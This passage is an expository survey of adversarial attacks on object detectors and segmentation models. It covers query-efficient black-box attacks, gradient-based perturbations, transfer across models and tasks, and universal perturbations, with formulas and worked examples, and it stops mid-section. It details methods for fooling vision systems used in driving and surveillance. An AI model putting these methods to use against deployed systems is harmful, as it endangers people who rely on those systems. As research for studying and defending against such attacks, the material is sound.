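# Query-Efficient Black-Box Attacks on Object Detection and Segmentation Models, and Perturbations That Transfer Across Them

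## Detectors, segmentation models and what an attacker can see

Object detection means finding the objects in an image, drawing a box around each one and naming it. Segmentation assigns individual pixels to objects or classes. Neural networks do both jobs in driving systems, robots and surveillance cameras, and they share a weakness that researchers first studied in image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. A small, calculated change to the pixels can make a network give the wrong answer without a person noticing the change. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, recalled two findings that much of the later work relies on. Networks misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with much stronger random noise, so the direction of the change matters more than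 its size. An image made to fool one network also often fools another, which is called transfer.

Transfer matters because people who attack a deployed system seldom have its weights. They can send images to the victim model (the model under attack) and read its answers. Each image sent and answer read is one query, and a black-box attack must use queries alone, or none. Queries cost money, run into rate limits and may raise suspicion, as Suya, Suri and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks on classifiers. Since about 2017, researchers have therefore tried to reduce the number of queries and to find single changes that defeat several models at once.

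### What the models return

A detector returns a list of the objects it finds. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) write this list as a table with K rows, one for each object, and six columns for the four box coordinates, the class label and the confidence score.

The network produces far more boxes than that. Several usually land on the same car, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression removes the extras. Within each class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards the others that overlap it by more than a set threshold (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two "car" boxes score 0.9 and 0.8 and have an IoU of 0.7, a threshold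 of 0.5 removes the lower-scoring one. A "truck" box in the same place stays, because the procedure only compares boxes of the same class.

Detectors come in three broad designs. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them. In the best-known example, by Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, a small network slides over some 2,400 positions, scores nine reference boxes at each, and hands the best proposals (300 are enough) to a second network that names and adjusts them. One-stage detectors such as SSD, RetinaNet and the YOLO family skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly across the image. Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR, fill a fixed set of slots, and training matches each real object to exactly one slot, so there are no duplicates to remove. (The slots go by the name of "object queries", which have nothing to do with an attacker's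 queries.)

Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still need non-maximum suppression, but their own one-stage model works without it by default and returns at most 300 detections. The model also has an optional second output with 8,400 candidates, which does need non-maximum suppression. An outside attacker normally sees only the short list. A candidate that a perturbation has almost pushed over the confidence threshold does not appear in that list, and this missing information is a large part of why detectors are hard to attack from outside.

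Segmentation models label individual pixels. Semantic segmentation returns a label map the size of the image, with one class per pixel, so two cars parked bumper to bumper merge into a single "car" region. Instance segmentation gives each car its own mask. Promptable segmentation returns masks for whatever the user specifies. Meta's first two Segment Anything models took a point, a box or a rough mask and returned one object per prompt. The third, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), also accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or a box around an example object, and returns a mask and an identity for every matching object. An attacker who does not know the prompt in advance therefore has to corrupt the output for many possible prompts.

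Nearly all these models begin with a backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features that the later parts use. Faster R-CNN's two stages share a backbone, as do SAM 3's detector and video tracker. YOLO26 uses a common backbone design for detection, instance segmentation, classification and pose estimation. This is the main reason to expect a perturbation to transfer from one task to another, because if it corrupts the features, the later parts all get bad input.

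### The perturbation and the gradient step

An adversarial perturbation is an array δ with the same shape as the image x, and the victim model receives x + δ. To keep the change faint, attackers usually limit how much any single colour value can change, and most work on detectors uses this kind of limit. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 10 allows each value to change by up to 10 in either direction, and all of them can change by the full 10. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in most of their experiments, where the perturbation looks like slight noise or can't be seen at all. Cai and colleagues used 8 for segmentation models but tested detectors at 10, 20 and 30, and the perturbations at 20 and 30 are more visible.

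An attacker with full access can find δ using the same kind of loss as training. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a given answer. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead. A detector's loss adds up errors in the object's class, the box's position and whether an object is present, and a two-stage detector has further terms for its proposals.

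The standard method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for classifiers, and Cai and colleagues apply the same step to detectors and segmentation models. For an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong output, the step climbs the loss measured against the original output y:

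δ ← clip( δ + λ · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)) )

For a targeted attack, which has to produce a chosen wrong output y′ such as "traffic light" where there is a car, the step descends the loss measured against y′:

δ ← clip( δ − λ · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y′)) )

Here f is the model, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and λ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly λ. The clip then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one.

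If a pixel's red value is 120, with ε = 10 and a step size of λ = 6, the permitted range is 110 to 130. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1, but steps of 6 make the clipping visible sooner. In an untargeted attack where the gradient is positive at both steps, the first step raises the value to 126. The second would raise it to 132, so it is clipped to 130. In a targeted attack where the gradient of the targeted loss is positive at both steps, the value falls to 114 and then to 108, which is clipped to 110. Colour values must also stay between 0 and 255. If a pixel starts at 250, a first upward step to 256 is therefore clipped to 255, even though the budget alone would allow values up to 260.

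Kurakin and colleagues called their version of this method the basic iterative method, which is equivalent to projected gradient descent under this kind of bound, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Mądry and colleagues also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments used small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, so applying the conjecture to detectors is an extrapolation, though nearly everyone in the field works with it. The procedure raises or lowers a loss but does not guarantee that the model's output will be wrong.

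Detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish attacks that make objects vanish, fabricate objects or change labels. They count vanishing as a targeted goal, with "background" as the target, whereas Cai and colleagues separate it from targeted attacks and consider it easier. Success rates for these two kinds of attack should not be ranked together.

### Levels of access

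The gradient step needs the weights. How an attacker replaces it depends on what the victim model gives away.

| Access | What the attacker reads | Where a direction can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights (white-box) | Everything, gradients included | The gradient itself |
| Scores (score-based attack) | Boxes with labels and confidences, or class probabilities for each pixel | Scores that rise or fall as the image changes |
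| Final output only (decision-based attack) | Boxes with labels, or a label map | Whether a changed image still fools the model |
| No queries | Nothing before the one real attempt | Other models |

Suya and colleagues split the second row further. Some systems return a score for every class, but commercial ones often return only the top few. Google, for example, has little reason to list all of the tens of thousands of labels its Cloud Vision service uses. A detector that returns one label and one score per box is close to the most restricted case, in which the attacker sees only a single top score. Suya and colleagues found just one earlier attack designed for partial scores, and built a stronger one. In targeted tests on a classifier, with up to 100,000 queries allowed, an existing attack that used only the label mostly beat both, so the partial-score attacks evidently made poor use of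 the extra information.

An attacker who can't access a model's gradients can try to estimate them. The textbook method is to change one colour value slightly, send the image, and see how much the score changes. The segmentation models that Cai and colleagues attacked on street scenes take images of 512 by 1,024 pixels in three colours, or 1,572,864 values. Measuring one value at a time, a single gradient would take about 1.6 million queries, and projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step. Practical methods change many values at once along random patterns, which reduces the number of queries to hundreds or thousands. Other methods don't estimate gradients, but propose random changes and keep those that help. According to Suya and colleagues, these tend to do better than gradient estimates when the perturbation is limited to a fixed ε, but they still need queries to find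 out which changes help.

When a model returns only its final output, a small change to the input often leaves that output unchanged, so the attacker measures a gradient of zero. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks on classifiers, shows that attacks limited to this output search in the opposite direction from attacks that can see scores. A score-based attack starts from the clean image and stays within the allowed perturbation size while it shrinks the margin between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival. A decision-based attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies, perhaps a badly distorted one, and moves it towards the clean image while keeping it misclassified. Detectors reveal slightly more than classifiers in this setting, because the edges of a box can shift before its label changes.

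The other option is to compute the perturbation by projected gradient descent on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and rely on it transferring to the target. This needs no queries, and it works better the more the two models resemble each other. Cai and colleagues tested how much the backbone matters. They computed untargeted perturbations on PSPNet, a semantic segmentation model, with a 50-layer backbone, and its accuracy (on a scale to 100, explained below) fell from 77.9 to 3.4. The accuracy of DeepLabV3, a different model with a backbone of the same type and depth, fell to 5.1, while that of PSPNet with a 101-layer backbone fell only to 24.2. In this test, sharing the backbone type and depth mattered more than sharing the rest of the architecture. Targeted attacks are harder, and their perturbations seldom transfer well from a single surrogate. Attackers can also combine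 surrogates with queries, and from 2022 they used a handful of queries to adjust how the losses of several surrogates were weighted.

Cai and colleagues count each test of a perturbed image on the victim model as one query, and their query budget Q is the maximum number of such tests for one image. They do not count the initial query on the clean image, which they use to choose the object to attack. That extra query adds 20% to a budget of five, though it would be negligible for a budget of thousands.

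### Two meanings of "universal"

In most of the literature, a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea for classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They looked for a single pattern v, within a size limit, that changes the predicted label of most natural images when added to them. With ε = 10, a pattern computed from 10,000 images changed the label that CaffeNet, an early classifier, gave to 93.3% of 50,000 other images. Attacking a new image then requires only adding the pattern to it. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that "universal" refers to transfer across images, not across models.

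Some authors apply the word, or the idea, to the opposite case, in which the image is fixed and the models vary. For example, Cai and colleagues computed one perturbation for a street photograph from Lindau, Germany. It caused both the detector RetinaNet and the segmentation model PSPNet to label the car in the middle as a traffic light. There is no evidence that the same perturbation would affect another photograph. Clearer names would be "image-agnostic perturbation" for the CaffeNet kind and "joint perturbation" for the Lindau kind.

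A perturbation can have both properties to a degree. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called theirs "doubly universal" because the pattern they computed on VGG-19 also changed more than 53% of labels on each of the five other networks they tried. Each property is measured as a percentage, and a high percentage for one is little help in predicting the other.

### How to score an attack

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with the real box reaches a threshold, often 0.5. For each class, the evaluator ranks the detections by confidence and works down the list, recording the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) at each level of recall (the share of real objects found so far). The class's average precision is the average of those precisions over all recall levels, and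 mAP is the mean over classes. Many benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues warn that definitions differ somewhat between papers.

The corresponding metric for semantic segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which the PSPNet figures above use. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the correct map assign to that class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, then averages the results over all classes. A successful attack lowers both scores.

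Targeted attacks need a different metric because the attacker wants one particular error. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack meets its stated goal, so it depends on how each paper defines that goal. Cai and colleagues count a success if the victim detector reports the target label in the region of the chosen object with an IoU above 0.3, a looser threshold than the usual 0.5. As written, the rule does not require the original label to disappear. Since non-maximum suppression works class by class, the detector can report both "car" and "traffic light" in the same place. For segmentation, they report the pixel success ratio (PSR), the share of pixels in the attacked region that take the chosen label. If the region is a stretch of road with 10,000 pixels and 6,900 of them take that label, the PSR is 69%.

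An attack can have a high ASR and still barely lower mAP. For example, a detector might get every object right in a set of 100 images, for an mAP of 100. Each image has ten objects, five of them cars, and the rest are spread over 19 other classes across the set. An attack then makes the detector label one car in each image as a "traffic light", a class that appears nowhere in the test set, and changes nothing else. The attack meets its goal on every image, so its ASR is 100%, although it relabels only 100 of the 1,000 objects. The detector still finds 400 of the 500 cars and reports no false ones, so the average precision for cars drops to 80. The other 19 classes stay at 100, and the false traffic lights don't lower the mAP because evaluators normally leave out classes without real objects. The new mAP is (19 × 100 + 80) / 20 = 99.

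The size of the drop in mAP depends on how the damage is spread across classes. If the 1,000 objects were divided evenly among the 20 classes and the attack hit all classes equally, each class would lose a tenth of its objects and mAP would fall to 90, but the ASR would still be 100%. An untargeted attack that ruins every box could take mAP close to zero without producing a traffic light. Once other groups began to re-test the published attacks, researchers disagreed about which of these numbers should be the main result.

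## 2017 to 2021: perturbations that carry over to other networks and tasks

An attacker who sends no queries has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. This is harder with detectors and segmentation models than with classifiers, because each image involves thousands of separate decisions, one for every pixel or candidate box, and the attack has to make most of them wrong. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers mostly studied perturbations made for one image at a time. They computed these on models they had full access to, then measured a different model's accuracy on the perturbed images.

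### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced an attack called Dense Adversary Generation, which treats both tasks as many small classification problems. The attacker starts by listing the targets. In segmentation these are the pixels, and in a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN they are the region proposals. Each target t has a correct label l. The attacker picks a wrong label l′ by shuffling the list of classes once per image, so that every "dog" pixel, say, should become "train". Background targets keep their label. The loss adds up one term for each target:

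L = Σ [ f(x, t, l) − f(x, t, l′) ]

Here f is the score that the network gives a label before it converts scores into probabilities. Lowering L pushes the correct label's score down and the wrong label's score up. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the network on the current image and keep only the active targets, meaning those it still classifies correctly.
2. For each active target, compute the gradient of the wrong label's score minus that of the correct label, and add these gradients into one array, r.
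3. Rescale r so that its largest entry is 0.5.
4. Add the result to the image.

The attack stops when no active targets remain, or after 200 iterations for segmentation and 150 for detection. Fewer than 1% of images still had active targets at that limit. The final perturbation is the sum of the rescaled arrays.

Unlike projected gradient descent, this procedure has no fixed ε. Each iteration changes a pixel value by at most 0.5, so 40 iterations could change it by up to 20, but the steps rarely all go in the same direction. The root-mean-square change to a pixel's colour was at most 0.003 of the full range, or less than 1 on the scale of 0 to 255. The results are therefore not directly comparable with later ones at ε = 8 or 16.

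Attacking detectors required another adjustment, because Faster R-CNN generates new proposals for the perturbed image and may classify those correctly even if the attack has made it misclassify all the old ones. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the overlap threshold for non-maximum suppression in the proposal stage from 0.7 to 0.9. This increased the number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image, so that most new boxes would be within a few pixels of one already under attack. They then kept only the proposals that overlapped a real object and for which the network gave that object's class some confidence.

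The attack lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 69.1 to 5.9. When the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbation, the mAP was 68.7, so the damage comes from the pattern, not the amount of noise.

The next table shows how the perturbations affected other models. The scores are mAP for detectors and mIoU for segmentation models. ZFNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet are image classifiers whose feature layers serve as backbones, and FCN and DeepLab are segmentation models.

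| What differs | Surrogate | Victim | Clean score | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | The same model | 68.9 | 7.2 |
| Training images | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 56.0 | 25.4 |
| Backbone | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 68.9 | 66.6 |
| Architecture | FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLab, VGG-16 | 70.7 | 45.2 |
| Architecture and backbone | FCN, VGG-16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 | 76.1 | 74.0 |
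| Task | FCN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 68.9 | 56.3 |
| Task | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | FCN, VGG-16 | 54.9 | 43.1 |
| Task and backbone | FCN, AlexNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 68.9 | 68.6 |

Changing the backbone weakened transfer more than changing the task. Perturbations made on a segmentation model with the same backbone lowered the VGG-16 detector's mAP by 12.6 points, while those made on a detector with a different backbone lowered it by only 2.3. The VGG-16 detector still worked after the larger drop, with an mAP of 56.3, so "transfer across tasks" in 2017 meant a measurable loss of accuracy.

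Xie and colleagues then added perturbations together, reasoning that if a perturbation barely affects another architecture, it should not weaken a perturbation made for that architecture. They summed four perturbations, from two detectors and two segmentation models, and the sum lowered all four models' accuracy scores below 6. This is a joint perturbation in the sense used here, although the attacker had the weights of all four models. The sum also lowered mAP from 80.2 to 64.5 on R-FCN, a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone that was not used to compute the perturbations. Each of the four perturbations alone had lowered it only to between 73.9 and 77.1. The R-FCN test used only 110 images.

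Leaving one model's perturbation out of the sum again shows the effect of the backbone. Without the VGG-16 detector's perturbation, the other three still lowered that detector's score from 68.9 to 47.5, and one of the three came from the segmentation model with the same backbone. The ZFNet detector shared its backbone with none of the other models, and without its own perturbation in the sum, its score fell only from 56.8 to 53.3.

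The sum is also a larger perturbation than its parts. Shuffled versions of other sums had almost no effect, so size alone can't explain the gain. The published results don't include a fairer control, a single perturbation scaled up to the size of the sum, which would show whether the variety of sources matters or a stronger version of one pattern works equally well.

### Flattening the features

If perturbations transfer because models share features, an attacker might do better to attack those features directly. This also requires no task loss, and therefore no task labels, which helps when the attacker doesn't know which task the victim model performs.

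Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, generated perturbations without a task loss. They maximized the distance ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ between the features of the perturbed image x′ and the clean image x, where F is the output of conv3.3, a middle layer of the VGG-16 image classifier. The first step is random because the distance is zero at the clean image and provides no direction to follow. RetinaNet's mAP on COCO fell from 53.8 to 22.8 with ε = 8 and to 5.2 with ε = 16. At ε = 16, the pixel accuracy of SegNet, a segmentation model for street scenes, fell from 79.7% to 32.6%.

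This method moves the features away from their original values in whatever direction works. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, chose a definite direction, towards sameness. Objects in a photograph become hard to make out when the contrast is low, and the researchers expected the same of a feature map. Their method, dispersion reduction, solves

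minimise Std( F(x′) ) subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every colour value

where Std is the standard deviation of all the values in the feature map. The attacker runs a classifier up to the chosen layer, computes the standard deviation and its gradient with respect to the image, steps against the gradient, clips to the budget and repeats. Labels and task losses play no part.

The gradient with respect to one feature value aᵢ is proportional to aᵢ − ā, its difference from the mean, so each step pulls outlying values toward the mean most strongly. Suppose a feature map has four values, 1, 1, 1 and 9. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 4. If a perturbation moves every value halfway to the mean, the map becomes 2, 2, 2 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2. The score of a later unit that detects the peak with weights −1, −1, −1 and 3 then falls from 24 to 12.

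Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, the fuller account of the method, generalised this into an argument. Let a later unit compute y = w · a, and let y be large when some useful pattern is present. The weights and the features then line up, so their covariance is positive. A small step of size α that flattens the features changes y by

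Δy ≈ −α · Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

up to a positive constant, and y falls. It makes no difference whether y helps to name an image, place a box or label a pixel. The argument has gaps, though. It treats everything after the attacked layer as a single weighted sum, when a real network has many non-linear layers there. It also shows only that the right answer loses score, and the rival answers may lose score as well.

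The best layer to flatten has to be found by experiment. Jia and colleagues recommended the middle layers, and their detector results with VGG-16 as the surrogate support this. RetinaNet's mAP was 18.3 after an attack on a middle layer, compared with 31.8 for a shallow layer and 34.0 for a deep one. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, however, attacking the deep layer did more damage than attacking the middle layer to both detectors they tried. The later experiments used middle layers throughout.

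In those experiments, Lu and colleagues computed perturbations with ε = 16 on three classifiers (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) and tested them on five detectors and two segmentation models, using COCO and the smaller Pascal VOC dataset. Dispersion reduction lowered performance more than every competing attack in 25 of 30 detection cases and 11 of 12 segmentation cases. On average, it reduced detection to 12.8 mAP and segmentation to 20.0 mIoU, compared with 16.7 and 25.9 for the best competing attacks, which targeted the classifier's own loss and randomly changed the image at each step to improve transfer.

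Those averages overstate the lead because the rivals' figures pool runs of different lengths. Lu and colleagues ran each rival with its usual 20 or so steps and again with the 100 steps they gave their own method. In the 100-step runs in their tables, the best rivals lower the scores to about 14.7 mAP and 23.3 mIoU, which reduces the lead from 3.9 points to about 2 for detection and from 5.9 to about 3 for segmentation. The tables also omit the scores on clean images, so they don't show how far each attack lowered the scores.

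Results varied more across victim models than across attacks. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Faster R-CNN fell to 2.8 mAP on Pascal VOC, while YOLOv3 fell only to 38.2. None of the surrogates matches YOLOv3's backbone, DarkNet-53, but that does not by itself explain the gap, because none matches SSD's backbone, MobileNet, either, and SSD fell to 8.2. VGG-16 was also the most effective surrogate on average, although none of the five detectors uses it as a backbone. The 2017 rule that the backbone determines transfer therefore holds less well when the attack targets early features and the budget is larger.

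Lu and colleagues also sent perturbed images to Google's Cloud Vision service, 100 for each of four tasks. They treated the service's answers on the clean images as correct, so the starting score was 100. They used its answers on the perturbed images only to score the attack, not to improve it. The object detection score fell to 32.9, and the service read only 4.1% of words correctly. An older attack lowered the object detection score to 36.5, but a gap that small means little with 100 images. The main finding is that a perturbation computed on a public classifier lowered the accuracy of a commercial detector whose design and training data the researchers did not know.

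Image-agnostic perturbations can also transfer across tasks. *Regional Homogeneity* (2019) reports that one crafted on a segmentation model degraded a Faster R-CNN detector more than several image-specific attacks did.

### One generator for several tasks

All the methods so far repeat a gradient computation for every image. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to produce the perturbations. This generator has one encoder, which reads the image, and a separate decoder for each task. Each decoder outputs a perturbation, which the method scales down to fit within ε. During training, the attacker feeds the perturbed images to a model whose weights are available and adjusts the generator to raise that model's error on every task. After training, a new image needs one pass through the generator and no gradient steps.

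The errors come in different units, and a task with large numbers could dominate the training. Guo and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise a weighted sum of the logarithms of the task losses:

Σ αₜ · log ℓₜ

Here ℓₜ is the loss on task t, and the weights αₜ were equal in their experiments. The gradient of log ℓ is ∇ℓ / ℓ, so multiplying one task's loss by 100 would not change its contribution to the generator's gradient. The same imbalance in loss sizes is more severe in later attacks that combine the losses of several detectors.

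They tested the method on photographs of rooms from the NYUv2 dataset, against a network that segments the scene and estimates depth and which way each surface faces. With ε = 5, the network's mIoU fell from 18.6 to 1.3. Three separate generators of an earlier design did equally well on segmentation and slightly better on depth, so sharing the encoder mainly reduced the number of parameters, from 3.77 million to 1.33 million, and the time to produce all three perturbations, from 342 milliseconds to 126. The perturbations also transferred to a second multi-task network trained on the same dataset, lowering its mIoU from 21.0 to 8.8.

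This attack makes three altered copies of each image, one for each task, rather than the joint perturbation its name suggests. Guo and colleagues did not test any detectors or report whether the copy meant for segmentation also spoils depth predictions. Against a system that passes one camera image to several models, an attacker would need a single copy that spoils all of their predictions.

### Rescaling the image during the attack

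Perturbations seemed to transfer poorly between segmentation models. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that perturbations from a single gradient step transferred well, while those from many steps did not. A perturbation computed at half resolution also had little effect at other resolutions. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) reported low transfer even for perturbations that succeeded on at least 96% of pixels in the surrogate.

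Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, traced the problem to two causes. The first is overfitting, in which further attack steps fit the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share. How fast this happens depends on the backbone. Transfer got worse after about five steps on PSPNet with a 50-layer ResNet backbone, but had not got worse after 10,000 on FCN with a VGG-16 backbone. They blame ResNet's residual blocks, in which a few layers compute a correction that the network adds to the block's input. With more steps, the perturbation overfits to those learned corrections, which differ from what other networks learn.

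The second cause is scale. Segmentation models recognise objects at several sizes, each model in its own way, and convolutional networks respond differently when an image changes size. A perturbation tuned to one model at one size may therefore miss another model. The remedy, the dynamic scale attack, resizes the image at random before every gradient step:

L = average over pixels of CE( f(S(x + δ)), S(Y) )

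CE is the cross-entropy classification loss, and Y is the correct label map. S resizes the image and the label map by the same factor, drawn anew each time from between 0.5 and 1.5. The attacker maximizes this loss over 1,000 steps with ε of about 8. Because the surrogate's input size varies, the overfitting disappears even with a ResNet backbone.

The table gives the mIoU on Pascal VOC under attacks generated on PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. The fixed-scale attack is the same method without resizing, stopped after five steps, when it transfers best.

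| Victim | Clean | Fixed scale | Dynamic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 16.1 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 80.6 | 39.0 | 18.6 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

Rescaling cut the remaining accuracy by more than half in every row, but the gap between backbones remained. A victim with the surrogate's backbone kept 2.6 points, while victims with other backbones still kept 16 to 20. Cai and colleagues later called this gap the attack's main weakness. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, was a much bigger obstacle than a change of backbone. A PSPNet trained this way kept 64.4 of its 73.5 points.

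The attacked scores given earlier for single-surrogate attacks from PSPNet, which Cai and colleagues published in 2023, match the street-scene results in Gu and colleagues' 2021 table to two decimals. They are very probably the same measurements and not a second confirmation. The clean scores do not match. PSPNet started from 64.9 in the 2021 table and from 77.9 in the 2023 one, which makes the damage look larger in the later paper.

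Whether transfer "can be easy", as the title claims, remained an open question. *TranSegPGD* (2023) reported better transfer than earlier segmentation attacks, but *SegTrans* (2025) still described effective transfer without extra computation as an unresolved challenge.

### No chosen errors and no feedback

None of these attacks could reliably choose the error that an unseen detector or segmentation model would make. Dense Adversary Generation assigns a wrong label to every target, but Xie and colleagues measured transfer by lost accuracy, so their tables don't show whether other models predicted the assigned labels. Naseer and colleagues used only untargeted attacks because those transfer better. Dispersion reduction cannot target a particular label, and its visible effect is mostly to make objects vanish from the model's output. Guo and colleagues ran targeted attacks only on the classifiers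 they had trained the generator against. Targeted transfer was still difficult in a later test by Cai and colleagues, where an attack using one segmentation surrogate and no queries gave the chosen label to 39% of the region's pixels on PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, and to 10% with ResNet-101.

The attacks also made no use of the victim model's outputs. Under dispersion reduction, SSD's mAP on Pascal VOC was 7.6 when the surrogate was ResNet-152 and 19.5 when it was Inception-v3. An attacker who sends no queries has to guess which surrogate will work best against the victim. Querying the victim with three versions of an image, one perturbed using each of the three classifiers, would show which surrogate worked best on that image.

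## 2017 to 2021: one perturbation for every image

The attacks described so far need a gradient computation, or at least a pass through a generator, for each image. An attacker computes an image-agnostic perturbation in advance and can then apply it to new images without seeing them first. This matters with a live camera, where there may be no time to compute a separate perturbation for each frame.

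### The original algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built up their pattern v from a set of sample images, as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to the next sample image. If the label already differs from the one for the clean image, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra perturbation Δv that takes the image across the decision boundary, the border at which the predicted label changes.
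4. Add Δv to v. If the result exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit. With a limit ε on each colour value, this means clipping.
5. After each pass through the samples, measure the share of labels that v changes. Stop if the share has reached a chosen target, and otherwise make another pass.

Step 3 relies on DeepFool, an earlier attack on single images from the same group, which finds the smallest perturbation approximately.

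Suppose images have only two colour values and ε = 5. Image A changes label once its first value rises by 4, and image B once its second value rises by 6. The algorithm sets v to (4, 0) for A, adds (0, 6) for B, and clips the sum to (4, 5), which fools A but is 1 short of fooling B. If B also changed label once its first value rose by 5, the algorithm would add (1, 0) instead and reach (5, 0), which fools both.

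Across six classifiers, the patterns computed from 10,000 sample images with ε = 10 changed between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F) of labels on new images. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. Shuffling the samples produced a different pattern each time, so a single network has many such weaknesses.

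The patterns transferred unevenly to other classifiers. The pattern for VGG-16 changed 73.1% of labels on the similar VGG-19 but 55.8% on CaffeNet. The pattern for ResNet-152 changed 84.0% of labels on ResNet-152 itself and only 46% to 51% on the others.

### Why one pattern can fool many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool a model on a typical image, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their universal perturbations needed a length of only 2,000, or about 5 per colour value. This difference suggests that the decision boundaries around different images are related, because otherwise a universal perturbation could do little better than random noise.

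To find out what the boundaries have in common, they computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images, which points straight at the nearest boundary. They scaled these perturbations to the same length, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which show roughly how many independent directions are needed to describe the columns. The values fell off quickly, while those of a matrix with random columns fell slowly. Most of the perturbations are therefore close to combinations of a small set of shared directions.

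They tested this on CaffeNet with perturbations of length 2,000. A random perturbation changed 10% of labels. A random combination of the 100 strongest shared directions changed 38%, on images not used to find those directions. The algorithm's own perturbation changed 85%. The shared directions therefore account for part of the effect, and much of the rest comes from how the algorithm chooses among them.

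The attack does not specify a wrong label, yet most images end up with one of a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues disputed this in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021). One of their perturbations made VGG-16 label 90.1% of images "brain coral". If that label filled most of the space, random noise should often produce it too, but only 0.1% of images received it under random noise. This argument assumes that the share of images is proportional to the size of the region, which was not part of the original hypothesis. Their second test does not need that assumption. When they computed the perturbation from images of a single class, the dominant label changed with the class they chose.

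They proposed instead that the network responds mostly to the perturbation, even though it looks faint to a person. When they fed VGG-16 the perturbation alone, the scores closely matched its average scores on perturbed images. In the deeper layers, too, the response to a perturbed image was more like the response to the perturbation alone than the response to the clean image.

Of 50,000 test images, 1,282 kept their label under one perturbation for VGG-16, 1,307 kept it under another, and 1,028 kept it under both. These images tended to contain strong edges or repeating patterns.

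### Imposing a label map

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) showed that one pattern could control the labels of all pixels on any image, and that the attacker could choose the output. This was not obvious, because the labels of neighbouring pixels depend on overlapping parts of the image, so an attacker can't set them independently.

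Their method is the targeted gradient step with the gradient averaged over m training images:

v ← clip( v − λ · sign( (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(f(xₖ + v), y′ₖ) ) )

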